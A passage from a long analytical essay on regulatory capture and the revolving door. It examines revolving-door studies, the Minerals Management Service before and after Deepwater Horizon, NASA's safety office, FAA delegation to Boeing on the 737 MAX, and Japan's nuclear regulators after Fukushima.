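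State examiners were also softer on larger banks, which pay their regulators higher fees. That could be economic capture through the agency's budget. But larger banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily switch to another regulator, and Agarwal and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered. In an earlier version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) said that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. In the 2013 version, they found no support for corruption or the revolving door as the cause. Because of this change, it is reasonable to treat this part of the work as less settled than the finding that federal examiners are tougher.

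### What may reconcile the results

Favours and schooling can both occur, even in the same person. What an official gains from leniency probably depends on whether she knows who is likely to hire her. Suppose that being strict with one firm lowers her chance of a job there by 5 percentage points, but impresses nine other firms enough to raise her chance at each by 1 point. Her prospects improve by about 4 points in total. If the firm she is strict with is the only likely employer, they fall by 5 points.

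Kempf's results fit this well, since accuracy helped analysts get hired by banks in general, while optimism about a particular bank helped them get hired there. The finding by Cornaggia and colleagues that departing analysts inflated only their future employers' ratings fits too. The patent examiner results fit slightly less well, because examiners were also generous to nearby firms that never hired them. Perhaps having a short list of likely employers is enough to make examiners generous to all of them.

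The future employer's interests also matter. A law firm that files patent applications benefits directly when the examiner approves them. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC may get more business when the SEC is tough, and it has no obvious reason to resent a lawyer who won large damages from another firm's client.

Discretion gives an official more room to act on whichever motive is stronger. Patent examiners decide largely on their own, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe their supervisors' review as mostly a rubber stamp. Among the bank examiners, federal and state scores differed most on management quality, where the rules leave the most to judgement. These cases suggest that favours would be hardest to find where a decision follows a checklist. But discretion cannot explain why SEC lawyers used it to be strict.

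That may depend on whether anyone can see good work. Damages and criminal charges are public, and the opposing lawyers, who may be future employers, follow the case closely. A bad rating shows up when the bond gets into trouble. But if a patent examiner properly rejects a weak application, the applicant abandons it and few people outside the case will know how well she did. An inspector who prevents an accident has the same difficulty, because nobody can see that it would have happened.

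No study has tested these explanations against one another, and the occupations differ in many other ways. But the recent literature has moved towards the same general view. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that whether the revolving door is desirable can vary by agency. If so, a finding about SEC litigators is weak evidence about a body that licenses reactors, unless its staff also have many possible employers and do work that outsiders can judge.

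### How little is known about safety

These studies measure patents, damages, bond ratings and bank scores, but not whether more people died or fell ill because an official hoped for a job. The Australian nursing-home survey came closer than most because it measured how toughly inspectors enforced standards of care, but it did not track what happened to the residents.

Bank failure is the closest outcome to a safety measure. Agarwal and colleagues found more failures and more problem banks in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners. A bank whose past federal and state scores were one standard deviation further apart was 40% more likely to become a problem bank later. They used problem banks for this test because too few banks in the sample had failed, and they acknowledge that the link may not be causal. The result concerns leniency in general, so it is not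 evidence that the revolving door makes banks fail.

Serious accidents are even harder to study because they are rare. Suppose lenient inspection doubles a plant's yearly risk of a serious accident from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Researchers who followed 500 plants with strict inspectors and 500 with lenient ones for ten years would expect about five accidents in the first group and ten in the second. Even if the inspectors made no difference, 15 accidents would split at least that unevenly by chance about 30% of the time.

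Violations that inspectors missed would provide far more data than accidents do. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found such violations by sending engineers to repeat the auditors' readings. Matching missed violations to inspectors' later jobs would show whether inspectors missed more at the companies that later hired them.

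## The Minerals Management Service before Deepwater Horizon

Serious accidents are too rare for much statistical study, but a large one leads to inquiries that can examine a single agency closely. On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out while the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing it for BP. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in the Department of the Interior, had approved BP's plans for the well.

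Many commentators blamed capture. Carrigan (2014) grants in *Captured by Disaster?* that MMS looks at first glance like perhaps the clearest case in recent history. But he thinks most observers focused on why the industry had captured the agency, and paid less attention to how far it had done so and how much that contributed to the spill.

### Three jobs in two places

MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties they owed on oil and gas, and regulated the safety of offshore drilling. Interior Secretary James Watt created it in 1982, mainly to improve royalty collection. Until then the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had collected royalties separately in each of its 11 regional offices. An official commission accused the Survey of costing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and said it could not stop companies from taking oil from fields without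 declaring it. Carrigan recounts in *Reform in Real Time* that hardly anyone objected to giving one agency all three jobs. The usual complaint was that Watt should have given MMS the government's onshore oil leases too.

The royalty staff, mostly tax and business professionals, worked in Colorado. The engineers, scientists and inspectors worked mainly in Louisiana, in an offshore unit that handled both leasing and safety. By 2010 MMS had about 1,600 employees and brought in $13 billion a year, which, according to Time's *Washington's Revolving Door*, made it the government's largest source of revenue after the tax service.

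After the spill, critics argued that the three jobs conflicted. An inspector who shuts down a well also delays the royalties from it, and officials who have just leased a stretch of seabed want a company to drill there. *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Honigsberg, 2011) points to deepwater permits that MMS issued in violation of its own regulations and to hundreds of exemptions it granted.

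### Gifts from the companies

About 50 employees in the Colorado unit ran a programme that let companies pay some of their royalties in oil instead of cash. In September 2008 Interior's Inspector General, Earl Devaney, released the results of several investigations into the group and its managers. He wrote of a "culture of ethical failure". According to Carrigan's summary, nine of the 19 employees accused had accepted gifts from the industry, including trips, event tickets and party invitations, and two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. At least one employee had an undisclosed second job. Three senior managers had ignored the restrictions on former employees and arranged consulting work for two retired colleagues.

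This is unusually direct evidence of improper relationships between officials and an industry. But the employees collected royalties, and the most obvious victim was the Treasury. These employees made up about 3% of MMS's staff and had no part in approving or inspecting wells.

The Inspector General's office published a second set of findings in May 2010, while oil was still flowing into the Gulf. These concerned the inspection office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, which did belong to the offshore unit. Inspectors there had accepted hunting and fishing trips, meals and sports tickets from offshore companies, and one had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. Mary Kendall, the acting Inspector General, was especially worried by how easily people moved between the agency and the industry. She noted that many of the inspectors and company employees had known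 one another since childhood, so friendship, as well as gifts and the prospect of a job, gave inspectors a reason to favor the companies.

The Lake Charles findings are more relevant to safety than the royalty scandal, but they do not explain the blowout either. A different office, the New Orleans district, handled the Macondo well, and most of the gifts dated from several years earlier. President Obama had appointed a National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, and its chief counsel's team investigated whether ethical lapses at MMS had played any role in causing the blowout and found no evidence that they had. *Noteworthy Macondo finding that has received little attention* (offshoreenergy, 2011) reproduces the passage.

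### How safety oversight fell behind

The case against MMS as a safety regulator depends much less on misconduct. The National Commission reported in January 2011 that the immediate causes of the blowout were mistakes by BP, Halliburton (which supplied the cement) and Transocean (which owned the rig). It added that years without a major crisis and large profits from deepwater oil had made the industry complacent, and that the government had become complacent too. It called for fundamental reform to give the regulators political autonomy and technical expertise.

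The agency's workload grew while its resources shrank. *Changing Direction*, a law journal article on the response to the spill, reports that leasing rose by 200% between 1982 and 2007, while MMS's staffing resources fell by 36%. About 60 inspectors covered nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf, or more than 65 each. The work also became harder as production moved into deeper water. In 1985 the Gulf had 65 producing wells in water deeper than 1,000 feet, and by 2009 it had 602. At a 2010 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, a speaker complained that MMS had trouble recruiting qualified engineers and inspectors. The speaker also said that the agency had let oil companies decide how to meet one of its requirements, which put them on "the honor system".

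MMS paid little attention to some of the most dangerous decisions. When the well blew out, the crew was preparing to seal it temporarily so that another rig could come later and start production. *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), by the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, explains that MMS left critical parts of this work to the companies and did not review how changes to the procedure affected the overall risk.

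MMS also relied on technical standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association. With few engineers, the agency had an obvious reason to borrow from people who knew the equipment. The Commission acknowledged the API's expertise but thought that being the industry's main lobbyist compromised it as a standard-setter, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*.

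The clearest example of industry influence is the long delay over safety management systems. These are written plans for how a company will find and deal with hazards and check that its staff follow the procedures. MMS and the API began working on such plans together in the early 1990s, and the API published a voluntary version. MMS took its first steps towards a compulsory rule in 2006, but had still not issued one when the Macondo well blew out. The Commission said the API had fought this kind of regulation for years. Grossman (2011) quotes the Commission's judgement that government attempts to increase oversight were "regularly and intensely resisted".

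In October 2010, less than six months after the blowout, the agency that had replaced MMS made the API's recommended practice compulsory. The text already existed and officials acted quickly once the politics changed, so a lack of staff cannot fully explain the delay. But the new rule was still the industry's own document, and the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) called the API's approach outdated in its 2016 review of offshore regulation.

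### Carrigan's case for political pressure

Carrigan accepts that weak regulation contributed to the disaster, but he argues that MMS did roughly what presidents, Congress and the public wanted, which was to produce more oil and collect more money from it. He disputes the popular explanation that the agency's conflicting jobs, or its friendliness with oil companies, had corrupted its safety work.

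Carrigan starts with how the agency was organised. The worst behaviour that the press reported took place in the royalty unit, which was far from the offshore staff and had little connection to their work. The two units even had trouble sharing the oil production data that the royalty staff needed to check companies' payments. If the desire for revenue had taken over the agency, its managers would presumably have fixed this. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* reports his conclusion that, if anything, regulation was getting in the way of revenue collection.

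Before the spill, the agency's overseers worried mainly about royalties. Between 1986 and 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, produced 34 reports on MMS's revenue collection, seven on its offshore management and eight that covered both. After the royalty scandal, members of Congress introduced several bills to reorganise the agency, but none proposed separating its three jobs. One bill would have merged the agency with the office that managed onshore oil.

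Carrigan also counted the congressional hearings at which officials from MMS or its successors testified. Many hearings covered more than one subject, so the subject counts for each period add up to more than the number of hearings.

| Subject | 1982–1995 | 1996–2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 22 | 1 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Environment | 41 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Leasing | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
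| Finding oil and gas | 28 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Revenue | 24 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All hearings | 77 | 41 | 14 | 12 | 5 |

In the 14 years before the spill, only one hearing dealt seriously with regulation, and that one was mostly about drilling on land. Meanwhile, Congress passed laws to encourage production. A 1995 law excused companies from royalties on many new deepwater leases, which led to record lease sales in 1997 and 1998. A 2006 law required MMS to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year, almost 70% of which had previously been closed to drilling.

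Presidents of both parties encouraged offshore drilling or a more cooperative approach to regulating it. In the 1990s the Clinton administration's campaign to reinvent government encouraged MMS to work more cooperatively with industry. George W. Bush opened almost all federal waters to exploration in 2008. Barack Obama announced a further expansion in March 2010, and less than three weeks before the blowout he said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

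Obama had some grounds for saying so. From 1975 to 2009, federal offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels. The Macondo well then released about 40 times as much in three months.

Public opinion had also shifted. In an April 1990 Gallup poll, Americans favored putting the environment ahead of economic growth by almost four to one. By early 2010, growth led by 15 percentage points. When Gallup asked people to choose between the environment and energy production, the environment led by 16 points in 2001, but energy led by 7 in March 2010. The spill restored the environment's 16-point lead, but by March 2011 energy was ahead by 9, its largest lead since Gallup began asking.

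### Testing the two explanations

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture begins with what the public interest required. On leasing, the accusation of capture fails almost immediately, because the main federal law on offshore oil calls for both speedy development and environmental safeguards. An agency that leased a great deal of seabed was doing part of what Congress had asked. It is much harder to see what public purpose the agency served by letting companies change a deepwater procedure without anyone on its staff considering the added risk.

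Oversight also failed to keep up as the industry moved into deeper and more dangerous water, although few rules became weaker. That might be capture, but it could equally be drift after a long run with few large spills. Most of that record came from easier wells than the ones companies were drilling by 2010, so it was a poor guide to the risk. The Commission's emphasis on complacency fits drift better than capture.

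Deliberate action by the industry is easiest to show for the safety management rule. The API opposed compulsory systems for years, and MMS went years without requiring them, which spared companies a legal duty. This comes close to weak capture of one important decision. Nobody has established how much of the delay the API caused, because the White House and Congress also showed little interest in new regulation. A compulsory rule might not have prevented the blowout, since companies could already follow the same recommended practice voluntarily.

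Whether weak regulation caused the blowout is disputed. Federal investigators reported in September 2011 that they had found "no evidence" that MMS's regulations were a cause, though they thought the agency could improve them in several areas. WRI's *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011) objected that this understated the government's responsibility. The objection has some merit, because the investigators included staff of the agency that had replaced MMS. A regulation can also fail to prevent an accident without causing it. No rule made BP take risks with the well, but a stricter reviewer might have stopped the company from taking them.

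Industry capture of MMS does not explain why politicians from both parties favoured more drilling for 15 years, nor does it easily explain why regulators became much stricter within months of the spill. They suspended deepwater drilling, ordered more tests of blowout preventers (the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency), and required outside engineers to check well designs. When a court struck down the first suspension, Interior issued another with much the same effect. Peltzman's model allows for such reversals, but it treats the industry as only one of the groups a regulator responds to, which is close to Carrigan's view.

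The timing of events weakens Carrigan's explanation. MMS began to regulate more cooperatively in the early to mid-1990s, and Congress passed the deepwater royalty law in 1995. Gallup's figures show the swing towards growth mainly from about 2000, and in 2001 the public still preferred protecting the environment to producing energy. Public opinion may have helped to keep these policies in place, but it is unlikely to have started them. The polls also asked about broad priorities, so support for more domestic oil in 2010 did not imply support for poorly supervised wells. Most people would probably have assumed that the government was checking the wells.

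Carrigan takes the lack of hearings as a sign that the agency's overseers saw no serious conflict between its jobs, but it could also be a sign of industry influence, which is greatest when nobody else is paying attention. Overseers can see an unpaid royalty in the accounts, but they may not notice an unsafe well until it blows out. Carrigan's evidence also cannot show why Congress wanted more drilling. If oil companies had persuaded its members, the industry had captured the legislature, and the agency would have served the industry by obeying Congress. Carrigan acknowledges that the industry supported expansion, but does not measure how far it shaped what politicians wanted.

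Carrigan is more convincing about the royalty scandal, which is weak evidence of how MMS handled the Macondo well. The Lake Charles findings weaken his geographical argument, because they show that safety inspectors had improper relationships too. Even so, honest inspectors would have had the same budget, as many platforms to visit and no more authority over the companies' last-minute decisions. The evidence best supports the view that industry had some influence over particular rules, that politicians had directed the agency towards production, and that a long good record had made it less careful.

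### What the break-up changed

In May 2010 Ken Salazar, Obama's Interior Secretary, ordered MMS split into three agencies. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over royalties that October. A year later, leasing went to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. Britain and Norway had separated leasing from safety much earlier. Interior said in *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies* that the change would give its engineers and inspectors greater independence, more control over their budget and a clearer mission.

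Carrigan thinks the split changed very little in practice. The royalty unit was already separate, so it mostly got a new name. The leasing and safety staff had worked together closely, and Interior took care to let them continue. A task force identified 49 points at which the new bureaus would depend on each other and arranged for work and information to keep flowing between them. When GAO reviewed the reorganisation in July 2012, the two bureaus shared a computer system and a New Orleans office, and a senior official told GAO that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems with colleagues in the other bureau.

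That review came less than a year after the bureaus had separated, too soon to judge whether the safety staff would act more independently. In 2016 GAO reported that further restructuring at the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental compliance work and enforcement. Any improvement in safety would also be hard to credit to the split, because new drilling rules arrived at about the same time and the government was spending more. Congress approved $29 million in emergency funds soon after the spill, and the administration then asked for another $91 million for 2011, to be funded partly by higher inspection fees.

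The Commission's co-chairs, Bob Graham and William Reilly, thought from the start that Salazar had not gone far enough. They objected that all the divisions still answered to the same senior official, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. They wanted a safety body "walled off" from the rest of Interior, with a head who served a fixed term of five or six years as protection from political pressure. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) had also criticised MMS severely, and Carrigan lists it among the proposals for spreading the agency's work across government departments.

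Carrigan calls the break-up a largely symbolic reform and defends it for that reason. Public anger faded quickly. By early 2012 Obama was again promising to open most offshore reserves, and that June Interior held a sale that drew $1.7 billion in high bids. Carrigan argues that a drastic reorganisation in 2010 would have built a temporary public mood into the agency's structure and made it harder to return to the older problem of uncollected royalties.

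This argument assumes that polls from quiet years show the public's true preferences. But people may have stopped worrying about blowouts because they had stopped hearing about them, even though the wells were as dangerous as before. Lasting protection for safety staff is most useful in those years. Carrigan himself warns that a symbolic reform can give the false impression that the underlying problem is solved.

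### The 2026 merger

The separation of leasing from safety lasted less than 15 years. The first Trump administration considered reuniting the two bureaus, and in April 2026 the second announced it would. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, which puts leasing, environmental review and safety enforcement under one director. Royalty collection stays separate to avoid conflicts of interest. All existing safety regulations remain in force, and the director has nine months to settle the new agency's structure.

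Interior argues in the order that having two bureaus duplicated managers, computer systems and support staff, and that a merger will improve efficiency and safety and serve the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. It answers the old worry about combining leasing and safety by saying that reviews mainly attributed the disaster to the companies' operational failures, not to the organisation of MMS. The Commission did blame the companies for the immediate causes, but it also wanted a different regulatory structure so that safety officials would have political autonomy.

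If Carrigan is right that the staff of the two bureaus never really stopped working together, the merger may change little in their daily routine. But it removes the separate head and budget that the safety bureau gained in the 2011 split. It also reunites the two jobs that had been most closely connected inside MMS. Royalties remain separate, but the royalty staff had always worked separately.

The industry may not have asked for the merger. Holland & Knight (2026) summarised comments by Jim Noe, an energy lawyer, who attributed it to a long-running effort to improve efficiency and not to pressure from oil companies. Staff shortages may turn out to matter more than the agency's structure. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reported that both bureaus had lost scores of employees and that the administration wanted to cut the new agency's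 funding, even as the leasing programme grew. MMS had also faced more leasing with fewer staff.

Opposition in Congress was slow to form. Some lawmakers seemed unfamiliar with the plan in April, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026). On 8 July, two days before Burgum signed the order, Huffman and other senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether the merger could weaken oversight (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026).

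On 3 August the Marine Minerals Administration proposed looser rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. In a press release that Oil & Gas Online reprinted, Interior described the proposal as a way to update the rules while keeping strong safety oversight. Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, notes that this was the Trump administration's second attempt to relax safety requirements there. It made the first before the merger, when leasing and safety were in separate bureaus, so the merger alone does not explain the effort to loosen the rules.

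## Inquiries into safety bodies at NASA, the FAA and Japan's nuclear regulator

It is hard to say how much industry influence, political pressure and complacency each contributed to the offshore case. Official inquiries have also examined three safety bodies where one influence is easier to identify. At NASA, safety staff oversaw colleagues in their own agency, so an outside industry had little to do with their silence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing employees to check Boeing's aircraft. In Japan, power companies lobbied for years against rules that their regulators were considering.

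### NASA's safety office after Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in a booster rocket. A presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, faulted both the joint and NASA's safety system. It recommended a new safety office that would have direct authority across the agency and be independent of the programmes it checked.

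NASA created a safety office that July. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which followed the loss of a second shuttle, the head of the office lacked direct authority, and other programmes and NASA's regional centres still funded the safety staff. Congress's auditors had warned about this in 1990 and recommended central funding, but NASA had still not introduced it 13 years later.

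In practice the shuttle programme "bought" safety work from a centre's safety staff, and its budget determined how much it could buy. The programme was paying the people who were supposed to challenge it, much as plants in Gujarat paid their auditors. An AI company's safety committee could have the same problem if its staff depended on the product teams for money. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at critical points in the safety process, and his duties included independently assessing his own activities.

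The safety staff also lost the ability to check claims for themselves. In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor. NASA cut mandatory inspection points by more than half, and experienced engineers moved to other jobs. The board wrote that safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's decisions or argue in meetings against people who almost always had more information.

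Legal independence did not solve the problem. Congress created an outside panel to advise on space safety after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. In November 1996, the panel reviewed the new contract and found that it had created no unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team reported that the programme was using past success to justify taking more risk.

### Normalisation of deviance

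In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how past success can have this effect through a process she called the normalisation of deviance. It begins when equipment behaves in a way its design does not allow. Engineers investigate, find an explanation and conclude that some margin of safety remains. When the next flight returns safely, they come to regard the anomaly as normal. They then compare any worse anomaly with the last one they accepted rather than with the original design.

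The shuttle's designers had assumed that hot gas would never reach the O-rings. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. Tests suggested that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, so they accepted erosion within that limit. The shuttle kept flying even after they found a joint in 1985 where the main ring had failed to seal and gas had damaged the backup.

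Small allowances can quickly loosen a standard. If reviewers accept any damage that is at most 10% worse than the worst damage a previous flight survived, then after eight increases of 10% they would be accepting more than twice the original damage (1.1<sup>8</sup> ≈ 2.14).

Vaughan argued that NASA's managers mostly followed the agency's own procedures for reviewing risk, rejecting the popular view that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. On her account, a crackdown on rule-breakers would not have addressed the problem. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold, and their own managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. This is harder to fit into her account because it looks more like pressure than habit. Vaughan attributed it to NASA's engineering culture, which required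 numerical proof when the engineers had only patchy data linking cold to damage.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003, after a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing during launch. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. They decided that this strike was also a maintenance issue long before any analysis had begun, and did not ask for photographs of the wing. Vaughan worked on the board's research, so the board's agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation.

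The board wrote that NASA's independent checks had eroded "slowly and unintentionally", which is nearly a definition of drift, but its evidence cannot separate drift from the effect of money. Safety staff who were funded by the programme had a reason to keep quiet about foam even if they still found it alarming. Tight budgets and the schedule for building the International Space Station also discouraged them from raising concerns.

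Reforms can also wear off. The Center for Public Integrity quotes the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's conclusion that practices from the time of Challenger, including "a silent safety program", had returned by 2003. The board also expected NASA staff to resist its recommendations. NASA did set up an engineering and safety centre funded from outside the shuttle programme, and the shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. But NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be about two in three even if nothing had improved.

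### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work for more than 50 years, because they know the aircraft and the agency has few engineers. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a system, fully in place by 2009, that let experienced companies appoint and manage them. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives. Their questions and concerns now went through company managers, partly to save the FAA's experts time.

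The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane's larger engines affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

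The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traced what Boeing's representatives had known and what had reached the FAA:

- In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system. An internal email warned that if Boeing called it new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Boeing later told the committee that the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS.
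- In 2016 a representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing looked into it, decided that no requirement had been broken, and made minor adjustments. Nobody passed the question on to the FAA.
- Several representatives knew that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The representatives kept this to themselves because no rule required them to report it.

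Information dependence usually means that a regulator relies on what the industry tells it. Here, the people withholding information were also formally acting for the regulator. In the second and third cases, no one had to lie. The representatives asked whether a rule required them to tell the FAA, found that none did, and so did not tell it.

The FAA also delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. A review by aviation authorities from several countries, quoted by the House committee, found that the FAA had first kept the safety documents for MCAS and then delegated them. The office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, about one for every 62 representatives, and six of the engineers were senior.

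Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, though the two groups may overlap. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

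FAA staff also came under pressure. The committee documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, including disputes over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. Still, 71% of respondents said that their immediate manager supported safety.

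#### Whether the industry captured the FAA

The House committee calls the FAA's failure "regulatory capture". Democratic staff wrote its findings, and Republicans on the committee called them "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But a committee set up by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound.

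Some of the evidence dates from before the crashes, so it does not depend on anyone's politics. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported weaknesses in the system in 2011 and 2015. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the aircraft, three unions warned that the Boeing office was concentrating on Boeing's certification needs and putting few resources into oversight. They thought it contradicted human nature to assume that a company with a lot of money at stake would always judge its own designs correctly. They also thought audits after certification were unlikely to catch the mistakes.

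The FAA case partly meets Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, deliberate action by the industry. In 2012 an FAA manager and a Boeing manager co-chaired the committee whose recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation. But Congress had ordered the FAA to work with industry on certification, so the agency was doing roughly what its overseers wanted, as Carrigan argued the offshore drilling regulator had done. The concealment of facts about MCAS is a separate matter, because it kept FAA engineers from making a decision at all and would have left an engineer with no sympathy for Boeing just as badly informed.

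#### Changes since the crashes

Congress tightened the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, the FAA has to approve the representatives they choose, and supervisors who interfere with a representative's work face fines. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation harder, but thought managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

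A month before that report, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The manufacturing fault was unrelated to MCAS, but federal accident investigators named ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor. The FAA capped production and sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories. It had issued the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX itself since 2019, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them. Boeing still employs and pays the people who act for the FAA, so the new rules have to counteract an incentive that remains in place.

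### The Fukushima inquiry

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the reactors' cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine, and gave it the power to demand documents. In its July 2012 report, the commission called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and said that the industry had captured its regulators.

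The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that by 2006 both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's grounds could cut off all its power. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but gave it no specific instructions to do so. That same year, NISA told companies to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, but it let TEPCO put off finishing the work until 2016.

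The power companies' trade association had lobbied against compulsory measures for severe accidents. According to the commission, the companies feared that new rules would force them to shut reactors down or would help opponents suing them. The regulators left the measures voluntary. NISA also knew of precautions the United States adopted after the attacks of September 2001, but did not pass them on to the companies. The commission thought these precautions might have prevented the accident.

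This comes closer to proving capture than the offshore or aviation cases do, because the commission could show what the companies wanted, why they wanted it and how the regulators responded. But NISA also depended on TEPCO for information. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, far above the 5.7 metres it had prepared for. It gave NISA this figure only four days before the disaster. A tougher regulator might have demanded such a calculation earlier, but it could not have acted on the figure before seeing it.

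The regulator was also only part of the cause. The Onagawa nuclear plant, which NISA oversaw too, was closer to the earthquake and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres, but it shut down safely. Its owner, a different company, had chosen decades earlier to build it nearly 15 metres above the sea.

In his introduction to the English version, Kurokawa blamed Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. Gerald Curtis, an American scholar of Japanese politics, objected that blaming culture excused the people who had made the decisions. The NASA and FAA cases support Curtis at least in part, since they show that deference to managers and industry is not peculiar to Japan.

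#### The regulator that replaced NISA

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners to five-year terms with the Diet's consent. The authority is administratively part of the environment ministry, but the ministry cannot direct its decisions. Its staff may not return to ministries that promote nuclear power, although the law allowed exceptions in the first five years. The authority broadcasts its meetings. It can also require old reactors to meet new standards, which NISA had no clear legal power to do.

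These rules let the government choose the authority's members. In 2014 it did not reappoint Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whose strict earthquake reviews had annoyed power companies. One of the two new commissioners it chose that year, Satoru Tanaka, had received research money from the nuclear industry. Changes in membership like these can make a board more lenient without anyone changing their mind, but Shimazaki's successor, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, was also strict. In February 2023 he cast the only vote against rules that would allow some reactors to run for more than 60 years. He also led the review of a reactor at Tsuruga. In November 2024 the authority refused to let that reactor restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, the first such refusal in the authority's history.

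### Bodies that stayed strict

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with three organisations that had better safety records, including Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear propulsion of US warships. By 2003 these ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board gave several reasons. Programme managers had to worry about cost and schedule, so other people controlled the safety requirements and any exceptions to them. The director served for at least eight years. Leaders asked for minority opinions, and if nobody offered one, managers had to look for objections. Naval Reactors had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, while NASA did not use its own accidents to train new engineers.

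Naval Reactors is an awkward example for anyone who thinks that separation is the key, because it designs, builds and operates reactors as well as setting their safety rules. That is a broader mix of jobs than the offshore regulator ever had. The separation that the board admired was inside the organisation. The safety record is also slightly less conclusive than it sounds. Even if the true risk of an accident were 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, there would be about a 6% chance of going 5,500 reactor-years without one. Naval Reactors also had no industry demanding permission to sell something.

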